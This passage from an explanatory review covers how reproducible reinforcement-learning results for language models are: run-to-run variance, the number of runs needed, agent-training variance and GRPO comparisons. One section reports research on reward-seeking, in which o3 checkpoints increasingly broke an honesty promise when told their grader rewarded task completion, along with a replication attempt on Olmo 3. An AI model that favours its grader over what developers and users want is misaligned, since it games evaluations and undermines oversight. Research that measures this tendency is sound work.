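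Verma chose a search-agent checkpoint that scored 66.7% and 41.7% on about 36 questions from each of two datasets. On 500 questions from each, the checkpoint scored 55.6% and 35.0%. Even with 500 questions per dataset, another version of the agent scored 30.8% in one evaluation and 23.1% in a second. That version scored higher than the others both times, so Verma treats its lead as established but leaves its actual accuracy unresolved.

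Choosing the measure after seeing the results has a similar effect. Verma compared several ways of stabilising a mixture-of-experts model. A combination of methods had the best validation accuracy at step 40, while GSPO reached the highest training reward over 100 steps. The combination never completed the 100 steps, so a researcher could name either the winner by choosing where to compare them.

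A precise score on a familiar benchmark may still be a poor guide to performance on new problems. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that training on a benchmark's training problems gave nearly the same score as training directly on its test problems. They conclude that such benchmarks cannot reliably distinguish further progress. But a model that has learned the skill the benchmark tests would also be expected to show a small gap. The small gap shows that the two sets of problems are alike and does not establish how the model would do on different ones.

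### How many training runs a comparison needs

Repeated tests of one model cannot show how much a second training run would differ. For that, researchers need to train each method several times. Verma gives the standard formula for the number of runs per method:

$$n\approx\frac{2\sigma^2(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the true difference to be detected, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the final score across runs of the same method. The usual values are $z_\alpha=1.96$, which limits false alarms to 5%, and $z_\beta=0.84$, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $\Delta$. With these values, $(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2=7.84$.

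In Verma's runs, which used one or a few processors, $\sigma$ was about 5 points. With that spread, detecting a 2-point gain takes 98 runs per method ($2\times25\times7.84/4$), and detecting a 5-point gain takes 16. Results in other settings vary far more or far less. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, measured standard deviations of 6 and 35 points for two skills of the same computer-use agent. The table also includes a spread of half a point for comparison.

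| Spread between runs | Runs per method for a 2-point gain | For a 5-point gain | For a 20-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points (illustration) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 points (Verma) | 98 | 16 | 1 |
| 6 points (Sahu and Pandey, stopping on time) | 141 | 23 | 2 |
| 35 points (Sahu and Pandey, clicking a filter) | About 4,800 | About 770 | 48 |

The result of a single run should not be taken at face value, because it gives no estimate of how much scores vary between runs. Five runs give only a rough estimate. If scores follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation may be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one, so the number of runs needed may be anywhere from a third of the calculated number to eight times that number. Verma also warns against using the variation between checkpoints of one run instead, because it measures something else.

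Most comparisons use one run per method. If the standard deviation between runs is 5 points, a method that is truly 2 points better would score lower than the worse method in 39% of such comparisons. A method that is truly 5 points better would still score lower in 24% of them.

Reducing the variation between runs can take less compute than adding more runs. In one of Verma's comparisons, runs that stored weights in a 4-bit format varied about a third as much as BF16 runs, which cut the number of runs needed from 56 to about 7. This result comes from one setup, and a format that makes runs more alike could also lower the performance of all of them.

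A consistent pattern can be visible without many repeated runs. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained coding models with 7 and 32 billion parameters against tests of varying strictness. Lenient tests, which used only small inputs, led to more programs that ran out of time or memory on large inputs. Strict tests led to more wrong answers on problems near the limit of the model's ability, and the share of hard problems solved hardly changed. This trade-off persisted across random seeds at both model sizes. The number of seeds a study needs therefore depends on how much runs vary in that setting and how small a difference the researchers want to claim.

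### An agent experiment that ranged from 0% to 86%

Sahu and Pandey trained a 35-billion-parameter model to correct particular mistakes on copies of real websites. The model reads screenshots and then clicks or types. A stronger model judged each step and supplied the right action, and the training combined GRPO with imitation of those corrections.

On a job-listing website, the agent kept wrongly assuming that it had already turned on the filter for remote work. Before training, it clicked the filter on 5% of the screens where it should have. After training, the figures for five runs were 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76%. The average was 53%, but no run was within 20 points of it. A simpler correction, stopping once an order was complete, worked 97% of the time on average.

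After repeating the experiment, Sahu and Pandey withdrew an earlier draft's claim that training could not teach the agent to find the filter, along with a claim about how performance depends on the amount of training data. The revision came partly from the extra runs and partly from better test data. The draft had tested the agent on screens from the same attempts that supplied its training data, whereas the later tests used new attempts. On the old screens, the agent seemed much better at clicking a prominent form field than at clicking the filter (92% against 36%). On the new screens, the gap shrank to 71% against 53%, and both figures varied widely.

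A follow-up experiment varied the training data and the seed separately. The seed explained at most 10% of the variation in results, and the testing procedure explained almost none. In the hardest case, 48% came from which examples were in the training set, and most of the rest came from differences between runs that should have been identical. Fixing the seed would not have made the results repeatable, and repeating runs on the same data would have missed about half of the variation.

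Ten runs of that case seemed to fall into two groups, with about 30% failing, but the evidence for two groups is weak ($p=0.07$). If there are two groups, the formula for the number of runs needed is only a rough guide, because it assumes that scores cluster around their average.

One agent's improvement held up on a stricter measure. The same strong model chose the test screens, supplied the training corrections and defined the right answers, so the click rates measure only how well the agent learned to imitate that model. For complete tasks, a program checked the website's database instead. On a copy of LinkedIn, the trained agent succeeded in 8 of 20 attempts and the untrained agent in 0 of 15 ($p=0.006$). The p-value accounts for chance differences between attempts, but not between training runs.

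### Reward-seeking in o3 but not in Olmo 3

Behaviour can be as hard to reproduce as accuracy. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model prioritise what its grader rewards over what users or developers want. The researchers made two copies of a model and fine-tuned them on invented documents. In one test, one copy's documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, while the other copy's stated the reverse. The model is *reward-seeking* in that setting if each copy, relative to the other, favours the behaviour that its documents say the grader rewards.

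They applied this to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The test was a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader said to reward completion | Broke the promise, grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the grader's supposed preference grew from 16 to 78 points. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model also sided with the grader more as training went on, while its response to conflicts between other authorities changed relatively little. The late model was therefore not simply easier to influence with documents. With about 300 responses per condition, the percentages are fairly precise for these checkpoints. But all the checkpoints came from one training run, so they don't show how often other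 runs would develop the same tendency.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports trying the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after RLVR. The effect did not appear. Using a different model also meant different training problems, different graders and a different amount of reinforcement learning. The attempt also compared models before and after RLVR, whereas Højmark's team followed checkpoints within a run.

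The Olmo result is evidence against the idea that RLVR always makes models reward-seeking, but it does not contradict the finding about o3. Repeating the original experiment would require OpenAI's internal checkpoints. Tests on open models would be more useful if they included a model deliberately trained to cheat, to check that the method can detect reward-seeking in such models. Højmark and colleagues did this with gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 points.

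### GRPO variants under matched conditions

Papers usually compare new training methods with GRPO, but the baseline may use older settings or different software. *DyJR* (2026) compares six methods in the same software, starting from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. RLEP and Ex-GRPO train again on successful rollouts from earlier in the run. DyJR, the new method, uses recent successes only to keep the model from making them too unlikely. DPH-RL also limits how far the model moves from a reference. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

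| Method | Average accuracy | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.6% | None |
| GRPO | 29.8% | 3 |
| DAPO | 30.8% | 1 |
| DPH-RL | 31.3% | 1 |
| RLEP | 31.8% | 3 |
| Ex-GRPO | 32.6% | 3 |
| DyJR | 34.1% | 3 |

Ordinary GRPO gained 11.2 points, compared with 15.5 for the best method. DAPO added only one point, in a single run, although its developers had reported an AIME score of 50, up from 30 with their first version of GRPO. This difference is partly because GRPO in this comparison already included much of what once distinguished DAPO, namely its higher clipping limit, a loss averaged over tokens and no KL penalty.

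By the formula, three runs per method give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.3 times the spread between runs. DyJR's 4.3-point lead over GRPO would be at least that large if the spread were below about 1.9 points, but its 1.5-point lead over Ex-GRPO would require a spread below 0.7 points. More runs would take a lot of computation, since each one used 32 processors for about 20 hours. Running each of two methods 16 times would take about 20,000 processor-hours.

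The comparison also comes from DyJR's developers, who chose their own method's settings in pilot runs but used the published replay settings for the competing methods. They selected checkpoints on the same six tests they report, but this gave no method an advantage over the others because step 240 was best for all of them. Their control runs tested a different remedy, an entropy bonus. A standard bonus scored 29.7%, no better than GRPO, and an adjustable one scored 30.3%. These single runs agree with the small gains that other teams found from preserving entropy alone.

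ARLArena's agent tests and Khatri's large mathematics runs showed that results for other variants depend on the task and the rest of the training recipe, so neither comparison supports a fixed ranking of the algorithms.

The choice of algorithm can also affect conclusions about rewards. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared four policy-gradient methods and tested GRPO on a problem with two actions that had the same average reward. REINFORCE behaved as expected, while GRPO favoured whichever action the starting model was already more likely to choose. This fits Shao's observation that training can strengthen existing habits even when the reward does not favour them. A surprising gain from a weak or random reward is therefore more convincing if it also appears with a simpler algorithm.
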